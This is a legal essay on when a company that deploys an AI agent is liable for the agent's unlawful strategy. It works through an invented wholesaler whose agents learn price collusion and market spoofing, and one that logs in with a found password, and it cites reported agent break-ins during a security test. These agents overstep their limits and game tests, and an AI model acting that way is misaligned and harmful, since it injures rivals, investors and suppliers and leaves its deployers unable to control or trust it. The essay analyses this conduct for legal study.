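# What a deployer must know to be liable for an AI agent's unlawful strategy

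## The problem, a running example and the basic terms

An AI agent is software that takes a goal and chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. Companies use agents to set prices, trade shares and deal with suppliers. The *deployer* is the person or company that uses an agent for its own purposes. The *developer* is the firm that built it. One company can be both, but a deployer often rents an agent that somebody else built and sees little of how it works.

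A legal problem arises when an agent reaches its goal by a means that would be unlawful if a person had chosen it. Much of the law on business conduct depends on what the defendant knew or intended. People choose their means as well as their goals, so a court can often infer what a trader wanted from what the trader did. With an agent, the deployer sets the goal ("maximise profit") and the software finds the means, so the deployer keeps the profit from an unlawful step that nobody chose.

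Bathaee (2018) gave an early and full statement of the problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. He imagined a trading program whose only goal is to make money. Its creators may be unable to tell in advance whether it will do so by manipulating the market, and a court may be unable to tell afterwards. An investigator can infer the designer's aim from the instructions in ordinary software, but a program that learned its behaviour from data contains no such instructions. Bathaee concluded that legal tests of intent become "impossible to satisfy". He noted that the law's heaviest penalties depend on those tests, so the worst conduct could escape those penalties when software carries it out.

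Prosecutors find this less puzzling. Daniel Glad, in *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), a speech on behalf of the US Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcers, said that intent lies in a person's choice to feed a pricing system and rely on its output. On this view, the test for a business leader is whether they knowingly used a system to do what would have been unlawful to do directly. Because the test requires knowledge, it applies to an executive who uses a model to disguise a price-fixing scheme, but it does not obviously apply to one who had no idea what the model was doing, which is the case that worried Bathaee.

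### One company, three agents

Calder Supply is an invented American wholesaler that sells disposable gloves to clinics. It licenses three agents from outside developers.

The *pricing agent* has instructions to maximise long-run profit. It reads the prices that rival wholesalers post online and has no other contact with them. After some weeks it has learned to punish price cuts. When a rival cuts its price, the agent drops Calder's price sharply, holds it down for a while, then raises it again. The rivals stop cutting their prices, and a box of gloves settles at $12 instead of the $10 it would have reached under ordinary competition.

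Some arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose a box costs $8 to supply, and Calder and one rival each sell 100 boxes a week when their prices are equal. A firm that is a dollar cheaper takes 50 boxes a week from the other. At $12, each firm earns $400 a week. If the rival cuts its price to $11, it sells 150 boxes at a margin of $3 and earns $450, which is $50 more. Calder's agent then responds by charging $10 for two weeks. The rival's best response is to match that price and earn $200 a week, so over the two weeks it earns $400 less than if it had left its price alone. After this has happened once or twice, the rival has good reason to stay at $12, and the two firms don't need to communicate for this to work.

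The *trading agent* invests Calder's spare cash in listed shares, again with profit as its only goal. It has learned that placing and cancelling orders moves prices its way. First it buys some shares. Then it places large orders to buy more, slightly below the going price, where they are unlikely to go through. Other traders see what looks like demand and bid the price up. The agent sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the orders. This is called *spoofing*, and a human trader who did it deliberately would break US law.

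The *operations agent* has the job of getting a late shipment out of a supplier's warehouse by Friday. The supplier's ordering site returns an error. The agent finds a supplier employee's password in an old email thread, logs in to the warehouse system and moves Calder's order to the front of the queue. On Monday the supplier notices the strange login, shuts the system down for a day to investigate and loses that day's sales.

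No employee of Calder asked for any of this or noticed it. Managers saw good margins, a decent return on cash and a shipment that left on time. Antitrust law (the rules against restraining competition) applies to the pricing agent, securities law (the rules for trading shares and similar investments) to the trading agent, and tort law (the rules on compensating people for harm) to the operations agent.

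### How realistic the agents are

Economists have already built something close to the pricing agent. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing simulated firms. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales. Its plain-language instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no hint that it should collude, retaliate or avoid price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The agents' behaviour fitted a pattern of reward and punishment, in which a low price from one firm led the other to set low prices for several periods, with the effect fading over time. The result also held in a later test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

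Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a considerable effect on profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both produced high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would have earned. A manager at Calder could type either sentence without suspecting that it had anything to do with antitrust.

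High prices are not inevitable, though. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which the cheapest seller takes every customer and theory therefore predicts a price near cost. Agents that posted one price per period after reading the raw price history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices drifted down towards the competitive level when agents instead read summaries of past results and set probabilities over possible prices only every 25 or 50 periods. This second setup also costs less to run because it calls the model less often. The outcome depends partly on the deployer's choices, so Calder cannot treat the $12 price as something that simply happened to it, even though whoever made those choices was probably thinking about computing bills rather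 than their effect on prices.

Evidence for the trading agent also comes from simulated markets. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built one with about a thousand trading programs and first used a hand-written spoofer to check that spoofing was profitable there. Byrd then added an agent that learned by trial and error. It could buy, sell, offer to buy just below the market and cancel, among other things, and its reward was its trading gains minus a small charge for every request to the exchange. It discovered by itself that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. When Byrd added a penalty for behaviour that looked like spoofing, the agent still made money, but less. The difference gives some idea of what a deployer could gain by not intervening.

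That experiment shows that accidental spoofing can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would, because Byrd chose the agent's possible moves and had already confirmed that spoofing with them was profitable. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, concludes from this and similar work that spoofing by agents "arises often". That seems too strong. One of its examples, a model that learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate trading, appears to be a system that, by Byrd's description, researchers deliberately trained to evade a detector. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that agents that optimise a reward with no awareness of regulation may find manipulative strategies, and it cites an artificial market where an algorithm found a pump-and-dump scheme (driving a price up to sell to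 those who follow). It also warns that estimation errors can severely undermine the opportunity to manipulate prices.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's own agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, expects such acts to become harder to trace as one agent divides a task among thousands of subagents.

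### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The standard American reference is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that legal scholars produced in 1962 for states to copy. The Code is not itself law, but *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a report for the US Congress, cites a count of 34 state criminal codes that it influenced, and federal courts turn to it for guidance because federal criminal statutes don't define states of mind uniformly. The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists the Code's four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these and requires no guilty state of mind.

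The examples in this table all concern Calder's trading agent, with different facts about the treasurer who runs it.

| Rung | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conduct or result is the person's "conscious object" | The treasurer wants fake orders to push prices up and sets the agent to place them |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the conduct, or "practically certain" of the result | The treasurer only wants profit, but has read the order log, sees the spoofing and leaves the agent on |
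| Recklessness | The person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An engineer warns that the agent may well learn to spoof, and the treasurer launches it anyway with no checks |
| Negligence | The person "should be aware" of such a risk and is not | The idea never occurs to the treasurer, though it would have occurred to a reasonable person in that job |
| Strict liability | None | The orders went out, and that is enough |

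When an agent is opaque, the distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most. A reckless person saw the risk, while a negligent person is at fault for not having seen it. On the facts given, nobody at Calder noticed the spoofing, so purpose and knowledge are hard to prove. Recklessness depends on whether anyone saw the risk beforehand. A treasurer who never thought of it can be liable only under negligence or strict liability.

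Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of a higher rung on the ladder also satisfies the lower ones, so proof that the treasurer knew also proves recklessness. If an offence names no mental state, recklessness is the minimum. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. This rule is one way the law deals with wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one suspects). Ignorance of the law is normally no help, so the treasurer has to know about the orders but need not know that spoofing is illegal. The mental state applies to each element of the offence separately, so any question about whether Calder "knew" has to specify what it had to know. Calder certainly knew, for example, that it had a trading agent and that the agent placed orders.

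Negligence also requires more in criminal law than elsewhere. The *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. In tort, an ordinary failure to take reasonable care is generally enough, so the same treasurer could be negligent in tort but not guilty of any crime.

### Criminal and civil cases, and who brings them

In a criminal case the state seeks to punish, by fines or prison. In a civil case somebody seeks money for a harm, a penalty without a conviction, or a court order to stop the conduct. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Crimes also tend to require a more culpable state of mind. Most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative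 AI, and some regulatory offences also require that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. However, Foster describes a class of "public welfare" offences, aimed at protecting the public, that need no guilty mind.

In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian. Just Security recounts that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Calder's treasury has no equivalent of the backup driver to charge. The guide calls this situation an "accountability gap", in which there are real victims but nobody obvious to punish.

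Civil law can fill some of the gap. In antitrust, Glad said, prosecutors can bring criminal charges when the evidence proves an agreement to fix prices beyond reasonable doubt, and enforcers can use civil tools when it does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, says in its overview of the law that most enforcement is civil and that prosecutors typically reserve criminal cases for clear, intentional violations. In a criminal case, a company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or up to twice the gain or loss from the violation if either is higher. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

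Government cases of either kind are *public enforcement*. In antitrust, the Justice Department can bring both kinds, the FTC brings only civil cases, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' antitrust laws. In *private enforcement*, the people who lost money sue for themselves, and federal antitrust law lets them claim triple damages. A clinic that bought 1,000 boxes of gloves from Calder at $12 instead of $10 overpaid by $2,000 and could ask for $6,000 if it could show that the price came about illegally. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Justice Department and injured investors can all pursue market manipulation, while the supplier would normally be the one to bring a tort claim over the warehouse system.

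### Three questions about Calder

We first need to establish what each body of law requires Calder to have known. The requirement may differ for gloves, shares and warehouse logins.

The next question is whether opacity protects Calder. Opacity here means a deployer's inability to predict or explain what its agent does, or its failure to look. It can be a defence only where liability depends on a state of mind. A treasurer who never opens the order log may be merely negligent, while one who opens it, understands it and carries on acts knowingly. If the law punishes only the treasurer who looked, a company that expects bad news has an incentive not to look.

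The remaining question is whether oversight duties should replace the knowledge requirement. An oversight duty is a duty to test, monitor or constrain an agent, and a deployer can breach it regardless of what it knew about the agent's conduct. Bathaee proposed a similar approach for agents that act on their own, in which liability would depend on how transparent the agent was, what limits its users had placed on it and how closely they had watched it. He rejected strict liability because a deployer who cannot foresee what an agent will do cannot take precautions against it. That argument has less force for Calder, which could have set up its pricing agent differently, or penalised its trading agent for spoofing, without being able to predict any particular price or order.

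## What counts as knowing what an opaque agent does

Suppose an investigator asks Calder's treasurer, "Did you know about the trading agent?" The honest answer depends on which fact the investigator means. There are at least four candidates:

1. The agent places and cancels orders for Calder.
2. Agents that trade for profit sometimes learn to spoof.
3. This agent is spoofing.
4. Spoofing is illegal.

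The treasurer licensed the agent to trade and may have read that trading agents can learn to spoof. On the facts so far, they had no idea that Calder's own agent was doing it. Calder may likewise know that its pricing agent sets prices, that such agents sometimes collude, that this one is colluding, or that its conduct is unlawful (if it is).

Many arguments about whether a deployer "knew" are about which of these facts the rule requires the deployer to know. When a federal crime requires a person to act "knowingly", the prosecutor has to prove that the person was aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, according to Just Security. The treasurer would therefore have to know that this agent is spoofing. Knowing that agents sometimes spoof isn't enough, though it can be enough for recklessness. The treasurer normally doesn't have to know that spoofing is illegal, except where a statute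 uses the word "willfully", as some on copyright and export controls do.

Suppose the treasurer opens the order log, sees the pattern, and leaves the agent running, honestly believing that traders are allowed to cancel any order. That is enough for a crime that requires only knowledge, but probably not for one that requires wilfulness.

Even detailed knowledge may not be enough to make a defendant liable for someone else's wrong. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider over its customers' piracy. Cox had received more than 163,000 notices of infringement in two years. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court nevertheless reversed a billion-dollar verdict. Cox was liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a claimant can prove by showing that the provider encouraged the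 piracy or tailored the service to it. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result for different reasons, pointed out that Cox could identify only internet addresses, which a whole household or coffee shop may share, so in her view it knew that infringement was happening but not who was doing it.

This rule offers a weak defense to a deployer that claims it knew only that some runs of its agent would break the law, as Cox knew that some customers would. Cox's customers were downloading music for themselves, whereas Calder's agent trades with Calder's money and Calder keeps the gains. The defense would be stronger for a developer, which supplies a general-purpose tool to other people.

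### Predicting, explaining and looking

An agent can be opaque to its deployer because the deployer could not have predicted its strategy, cannot explain the strategy afterwards, or did not look. Defendants and commentators often use "black box" for all three, although they are relevant to different mental states.

Inability to predict what an agent will do matters most to recklessness and negligence, which both concern risks that were still ahead when the deployer acted. How much it helps the deployer depends on how specific the prediction must be. Nobody at Calder could have predicted that the agent would bid for 5,000 shares at 10:14 on a Tuesday and cancel nine seconds later. It was much easier to predict that an agent with profit as its only goal, free to cancel its orders, might learn to spoof. Rules based on foreseeable harm, such as those in tort law, usually require only this more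 general prediction. Unpredictability also stops being an excuse once the agent is running and leaving records. The treasurer who reads Tuesday's log on Wednesday knows what the agent did, even if it was surprising.

A person can know what an agent does without knowing why, so the inability to explain an agent matters much less than its prominence in the debate suggests. If the log shows the same sequence forty times a day (buy, place large bids, sell, cancel the bids), the treasurer who reads it has the relevant facts, even if no engineer can say which numbers inside the model produced the trades. The exception is a rule that defines the unlawful act by its purpose. Spoofing, for example, means bidding with the intent to cancel. Traders also cancel orders for many honest reasons, so the lack of an explanation makes it harder to show that anything unlawful happened. But prosecutors can't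 observe a human trader's intent directly either. They prove it from circumstantial evidence, and a repeated sequence that makes money only if other traders misread the bids is such evidence.

Whether a deployer checks an agent's outputs affects what the deployer knows, and not checking is the only kind of opacity that the deployer chooses. In an example from a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, a company lets an autonomous system write to investors, and some of the system's statements are false. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the paper as saying that criminal liability becomes difficult because "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent". According to Wiggin, the paper defines opacity as not knowing how or why a system produces certain outputs. That definition describes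 the company's problem poorly, because the statements were in plain English and anybody in the office could have read them.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* lists three features of autonomous systems identified by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. The features are unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited power to control the output. All three are properties of the system, so a deployer that could have checked what its agent was doing but did not can't blame the technology for its ignorance.

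### Wilful blindness and the copied deep fryer

The law has long used the doctrine of willful blindness to deal with people who choose not to look, but the doctrine is narrower than its name suggests. The leading American statement of it is in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Its competitor Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a US patent attorney for an opinion that it had the right to use the design. According to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, Pentalpha did not tell the attorney that it had copied SEB's product. When SEB sued it for inducing others to infringe the patent, Pentalpha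 answered that it had not known the patent existed.

The Supreme Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge, and that wilful blindness can satisfy this requirement. According to Rantanen (2011), to be wilfully blind, a defendant must "subjectively" believe there is a "high probability" that a fact is true and take "deliberate actions" to avoid finding out.

Each part of the first element limits who can meet it. "Subjectively" means that the defendant actually held the belief, so showing that a reasonable person would have held it is not enough. "High probability" excludes a defendant who thought there was only some chance. The Court gave no percentage, but a treasurer who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of spoofing surely does not meet the standard. The belief must also be about a particular fact. Pentalpha had to believe that the product it had copied was patented. Calder's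 treasurer would have to believe that this agent is spoofing, and a general belief that misconduct by trading software is common would not count.

The second element requires the defendant to act. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. According to Mondaq's account of the case, the Supreme Court faulted this test for accepting a merely "known risk" and for demanding only "deliberate indifference" to it, when "active efforts" to avoid knowing were necessary. Pentalpha's conduct fits the stricter test well, because it asked its attorney a question while withholding the fact most likely to produce an unwelcome answer.

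The justification for treating willfully blind people as having knowledge is that they are just as culpable as people who actually know. Day Pitney quotes the Court as reasoning that people who "know enough to blind themselves" to direct proof in effect already know. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, wrote that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy (quoted in General Patent Corporation's *Supreme Court Finds "Willful Blindness" and Induced Infringement in Global-Tech/SEB Patent Case*). His point has some force for AI agents, because a court that stretches "knowledge" to cover new technology is doing what the legislature could do itself. But the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) concluded that the majority's standard potentially governs every federal criminal case in which knowledge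 is an issue.

The *Model Penal Code* requires only awareness of a high probability. A treasurer who strongly suspects spoofing and never opens the log therefore has knowledge under the Code, while under *Global-Tech* a federal prosecutor would still have to prove a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth. This difference could decide the case if the treasurer did nothing more than leave the log unopened.

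Recklessness drops the high probability as well as the deliberate step. A treasurer who believes there is a one-in-twenty chance of spoofing, with no good reason for running that risk, can be reckless. How much the defendant must have noticed varies between courts. Rapp, in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, observes that the standard American summary of tort law defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, and that courts have never managed to interpret that definition consistently. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts, the Supreme Court noted a general difference between civil and criminal cases. Civil law usually covers a risk "so obvious that it should be known", while criminal law usually requires the person to have been aware of it. (Securities law has a version of its own.)

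Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable treasurer would have known, regardless of what the defendant actually knew. A claimant can therefore prove it with evidence about ordinary practice in corporate treasuries, without showing what the defendant thought. This can be enough in a civil claim. It does not satisfy a criminal statute that requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly", although a jury that hears how obvious something was may well conclude that the defendant noticed it.

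### How specific a warning has to be

After the incidents of the past year, few companies can claim to be unaware that AI agents sometimes break rules. A prosecutor will have more difficulty proving what a company knew about the agent in question. Just Security collects several older cases that show how far general awareness can fall short of that knowledge.

In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of a California apartment building. The dogs had threatened people and other animals or got out of control about 30 times before. Neighbours and professionals had told their owner, Marjorie Knoller, to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that the charge required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life, "no more,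 and no less". The warnings supported the case against Knoller because they all concerned these two dogs, whereas knowing only that big dogs sometimes bite would have fallen far short of the required awareness.

Ford's position was less clear. Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about a design flaw and put cost savings first. On their account, Ford knew of a specific flaw, but that flaw only raised the chance of fire in any single car. The jury acquitted the company.

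In 2014, the government charged FedEx over drugs it had shipped for illegal online pharmacies. The government alleged that drug regulators and members of Congress had repeatedly told the company that such pharmacies were breaking the law. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. By then, the judge had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who spoke to FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy.

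Just Security concludes that an AI developer would probably face criminal liability only after receiving repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm and then refusing to adopt feasible safeguards. That seems right for homicide, but these cases offer little support for a more general rule. Juries don't give reasons for acquittals, and prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case against FedEx, which in any case was accused of helping other people commit crimes. A deployer is closer to Knoller than to FedEx because it controls the agent and decides each day whether to run it, as Knoller decided whether to take her dog out.

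### Four deployers

The first case is a treasurer who reads no logs, has received no warnings and has never considered the possibility of spoofing. They don't know about the spoofing, and they are not wilfully blind, because they have no belief about it and have done nothing to avoid forming one. They are not reckless in the criminal sense either. A civil court could well find them negligent, since a reasonable person who hands the company's cash to software checks now and then what it is doing. If the risk was obvious enough, some civil courts would also call this recklessness.

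The law should not reward a treasurer who suspects something and leaves a log unopened for a year, and the *Model Penal Code* already reflects this. One can argue that the same should apply to a treasurer who suspects nothing, because leaving the log unopened is as much a choice as switching it off. But that treasurer isn't avoiding any particular fact, and saying that they "knew" would treat carelessness as knowledge. If they deserve a penalty, it should be one that the law attaches to carelessness.

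The case changes if an engineer writes, "I looked at last week's orders and I'm fairly sure the agent is spoofing," and the treasurer turns off logging that afternoon. Both elements of *Global-Tech* are then present. The message gives the treasurer reason to believe there is a high probability that the agent is spoofing, and turning off the log is a deliberate step that prevents the treasurer from confirming it. If the engineer had written only that agents of this type can learn to spoof, the step would be just as deliberate, but the belief would be much weaker, and the treasurer would probably be no worse than reckless.

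The defence will say that companies turn off logs for innocent reasons, such as saving storage, speeding up systems and protecting confidential data. This is a serious answer, because the second element requires a step taken to avoid learning the truth. An internal discussion of storage bills that began months earlier would support this defence, and timing is the best evidence against it. The treasurer could also say that they never believed the warning because they thought the engineer was an alarmist. But somebody who was confident that the log was clean had no obvious reason to get rid of it, so a deliberate step to avoid the truth is also some evidence of the first element, that the treasurer believed the warning.

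Suppose next that the vendor tells the treasurer, before the sale, that about one run in a hundred breaks trading rules. Calder runs the agent once every trading day, or about 250 times a year. If runs are independent of each other, the chance of a whole year without a violation is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8 per cent. The treasurer can therefore be 99 per cent confident that any given run will be clean, but 92 per cent confident at the start of the year that at least one run will break the rules. After only 69 runs, a violation is more likely than not. A company that runs the agent a thousand times has about a one in 23,000 chance of avoiding a violation, so a violation is "practically certain" on any reading of that phrase.

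Whether the treasurer knew therefore depends on what the rule requires a deployer to know. If it requires knowledge of the violation in the indictment, such as the orders of 14 March, the treasurer thought that violation only 1 per cent likely and so did not know of it. If it is enough to know that violations will occur, the treasurer knew almost from the start. The first reading fits criminal law better, because prosecutors charge particular acts and the mental state attaches to the facts of those acts. On that reading, recklessness describes the treasurer most accurately, because the treasurer was aware of the risk, had a figure for it and went ahead. Whether the risk was unjustified depends on what the violations were, what it would have cost to catch them and whether Calder tried.

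There is a strong argument that this is too lenient. A person who posts a thousand parcels knowing that ten contain explosives can hardly plead ignorance because they don't know which ten. But nearly every large organisation is in a similar position about something. A haulage company with a thousand drivers is practically certain that some of them will speed this week, and nobody thinks that it knowingly speeds. The two cases seem to differ in whether the activity is worth having despite the harm and whether the person took the available precautions, which are questions of recklessness and negligence. The bare figure does little to answer them, because "breaks rules" might mean illegal manipulation or a missed reporting deadline, and the vendor may have measured it in markets quite unlike Calder's.

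The last deployer is a treasurer whose careful testing found no spoofing. Engineers ran the agent in a simulated market, searched its orders for spoofing and kept sampling them after launch. The treasurer honestly believes that the agent does not spoof. That belief rules out knowledge and wilful blindness, and it rules out criminal recklessness unless the treasurer saw and ignored a risk that remained after the tests. If the testing was also as good as a reasonable company would have done, negligence fails too, and strict liability is the only remaining basis for liability.

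It is unclear what counts as testing "carefully". An agent that spoofs in one run out of a hundred will pass a hundred test runs without a violation about 37 per cent of the time, and it takes around 300 runs to bring that below 5 per cent. A test can also be designed in a way that cannot reveal the violation. If Calder tested its pricing agent against a file of last year's prices, it would never see collusion, however many times it ran the test, because the strategy works only on rivals that react. A treasurer who didn't realise this has made a mistake, which may be negligent, but one who understood it, strongly suspected collusion and chose the old prices for that reason is in much the same position as Pentalpha with its attorney.

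### Whether agents defeat criminal law

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, argue that prosecutors will struggle to convict anybody when an agent commits the misconduct. (They use "scienter" for a guilty mind in general, not only in securities cases.) Their argument rests on two hypotheticals. In the first, a struggling hospital uses an agent to assign billing codes and send invoices to the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law, but after some months the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and begins to inflate the codes. In the second, a small trading firm also tells its agent to obey the law. The firm does not know that the agent's training material contained a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress made spoofing explicitly illegal. The agent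 decides that spoofing is allowed and spoofs extensively.

Peterson and Nolette write that no human in either case acted "knowingly" or "willfully". The staff were at worst negligent, and these statutes do not punish negligence. Constitutional due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for acts they neither took part in nor knew about. The companies are hard to convict too, because corporate guilt normally depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Even if a court treated the software as an employee, its "intent" would be mostly impossible to establish. Peterson and Nolette expect only the most aggressive prosecutors to bring charges. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) likewise finds no guilty mind in either the developer or the user when a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find it running a pyramid scheme.

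This is correct on the facts given, but the hypotheticals end while everyone is still ignorant. A hospital sends invoices every month. Once a clerk tells a manager that the codes don't match the medical files, a manager who lets the agent carry on knows about every inflated invoice from then on. If receipts jumped while patient numbers stayed flat, a prosecutor would also look for an email in which one person suggested an audit and another said not to bother. That could support wilful blindness, provided that the second person strongly suspected fraud. Both arguments require a human who learned or suspected something, and they apply only to later invoices, not to those from the first month.

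The outdated law book in the trading example does not matter. The spoofing offence that Peterson and Nolette cite requires a person to act knowingly, which means knowing the facts. A person at the firm who had seen and understood the orders could be guilty even if they shared the agent's mistake about the law. Nobody would be guilty if no one had seen the orders, even if the agent had been trained on current law. The offence is in the statute on futures and other commodities, so a firm that traded only shares would face different rules. The hospital case is harder for prosecutors because health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully".

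A bolder reply is that the deployer need only have knowingly decided to use the agent, and need not have known its strategy. Glad leans this way in the speech for the antitrust prosecutors, locating intent in the choice to feed a pricing system and rely on its output. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, made a similar point to the Law Gazette. He said that in the real world someone has always decided to deploy the AI, and that in most real examples its use causes the harm. Lavy was talking about private law, where the point is a good one because a claimant can argue that the decision to deploy was careless. It does not carry over to crimes that require knowledge, because knowingly deploying a billing agent, as the hospital's managers did, is legal.

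Where the legislature has made recklessness sufficient, as Indiana had for homicide, a prosecutor can charge a deployer that saw the danger and went ahead. Otherwise, Peterson and Nolette expect enforcers to turn to civil statutes, some of which provide for double or triple damages. They also predict that jurors will come to understand agents better and may then find that people like the hospital's managers acted knowingly. That prediction seems only partly right. Familiarity with agents will help prosecutors prove recklessness, because jurors will find it harder to believe a treasurer who says the risk never occurred to them, but it won't establish that the treasurer knew a particular agent was inflating a particular bill.

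The remaining option is to change the offences. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the required mental state to gross or ordinary negligence, or remove it. They point to the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which makes individual officers strictly liable for misdemeanours under the federal food and drug statute. Legislatures could extend that doctrine to the use of agents. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. His strict liability proposal would base liability on general awareness of the risk, which counts for little under a knowledge requirement, and would look to the public's awareness rather than the defendant's. Once learned spoofing became common knowledge, the proposal would cover the treasurer who reads no logs as well as the one who tested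 carefully and found nothing.

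## Whether the agent's act is the deployer's act

Before a court asks what Calder knew about the spoofing, it has to decide whether Calder did any spoofing. A company can't physically act, so the law needs rules for *attribution*, which means treating what somebody or something else did as the company's own act. Courts attribute conduct and states of mind separately, and a company can be responsible for an act that nobody in charge ever thought about. If a Calder driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, Calder has to pay even if no manager knew what the driver was doing.

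A court could attribute an AI agent's conduct to the deployer under any of three existing rules. It could treat the agent as a tool, as a blameless person whom the deployer is using, or as an employee.

### The agent as a tool

A person who uses a tool is responsible for what the tool does. If a farmer sets a trap in a barn and it injures a visitor while the farmer is on holiday, the farmer is responsible. The rule fits software easily because a tool needs no legal personality. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary of the law on acting for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

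Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, defended this view at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, when an interviewer asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes his answer at length. Ferguson said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". He described a joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does, and said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

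These were conference remarks, and Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports them. They do suggest how the agency will approach its next cases. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for safety. Reuters understood Ferguson to mean developers. But Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, argues that Ferguson's reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, which is often the deploying company's own staff.

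Ferguson also made a weaker, factual claim. He said that when companies had described agents as out of control, the audit trails later showed that somebody had told the agents to do what they did. That may be true of the incidents he had in mind, but at Calder the trail would show an instruction to get a shipment out by Friday, followed by a login that nobody had asked for. Unlike a hammer, the agent chose that step itself. The tool rule still makes the login Calder's act because Calder set the agent going, just as the farmer is responsible for whoever walks into the trap. But the rule doesn't establish whether Calder wanted the login.

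Ferguson has treated knowledge as important when someone other than the accused company used the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing software could generate fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought that the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. That fits his later remarks well enough, because Rytr supplied the tool and its customers used it. Calder would be in the position of Rytr's customers.

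### The innocent agent

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through somebody blameless. Lawyers call the blameless person an *innocent agent* and treat the agent's act as that of the person behind it. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the child's nurse laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The boy was an innocent agent, so the mother was guilty of murder even though she hadn't planned for him to give the baby the poison.

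The *Model Penal Code* applies this rule to anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the prohibited thing. Software isn't a person under the Code, so on a strict reading the rule doesn't cover it. But the federal equivalent punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they had done it directly, and it doesn't require that a person carry out the act. The difference probably has little practical effect, because a court that couldn't call the software an innocent agent could call it a tool.

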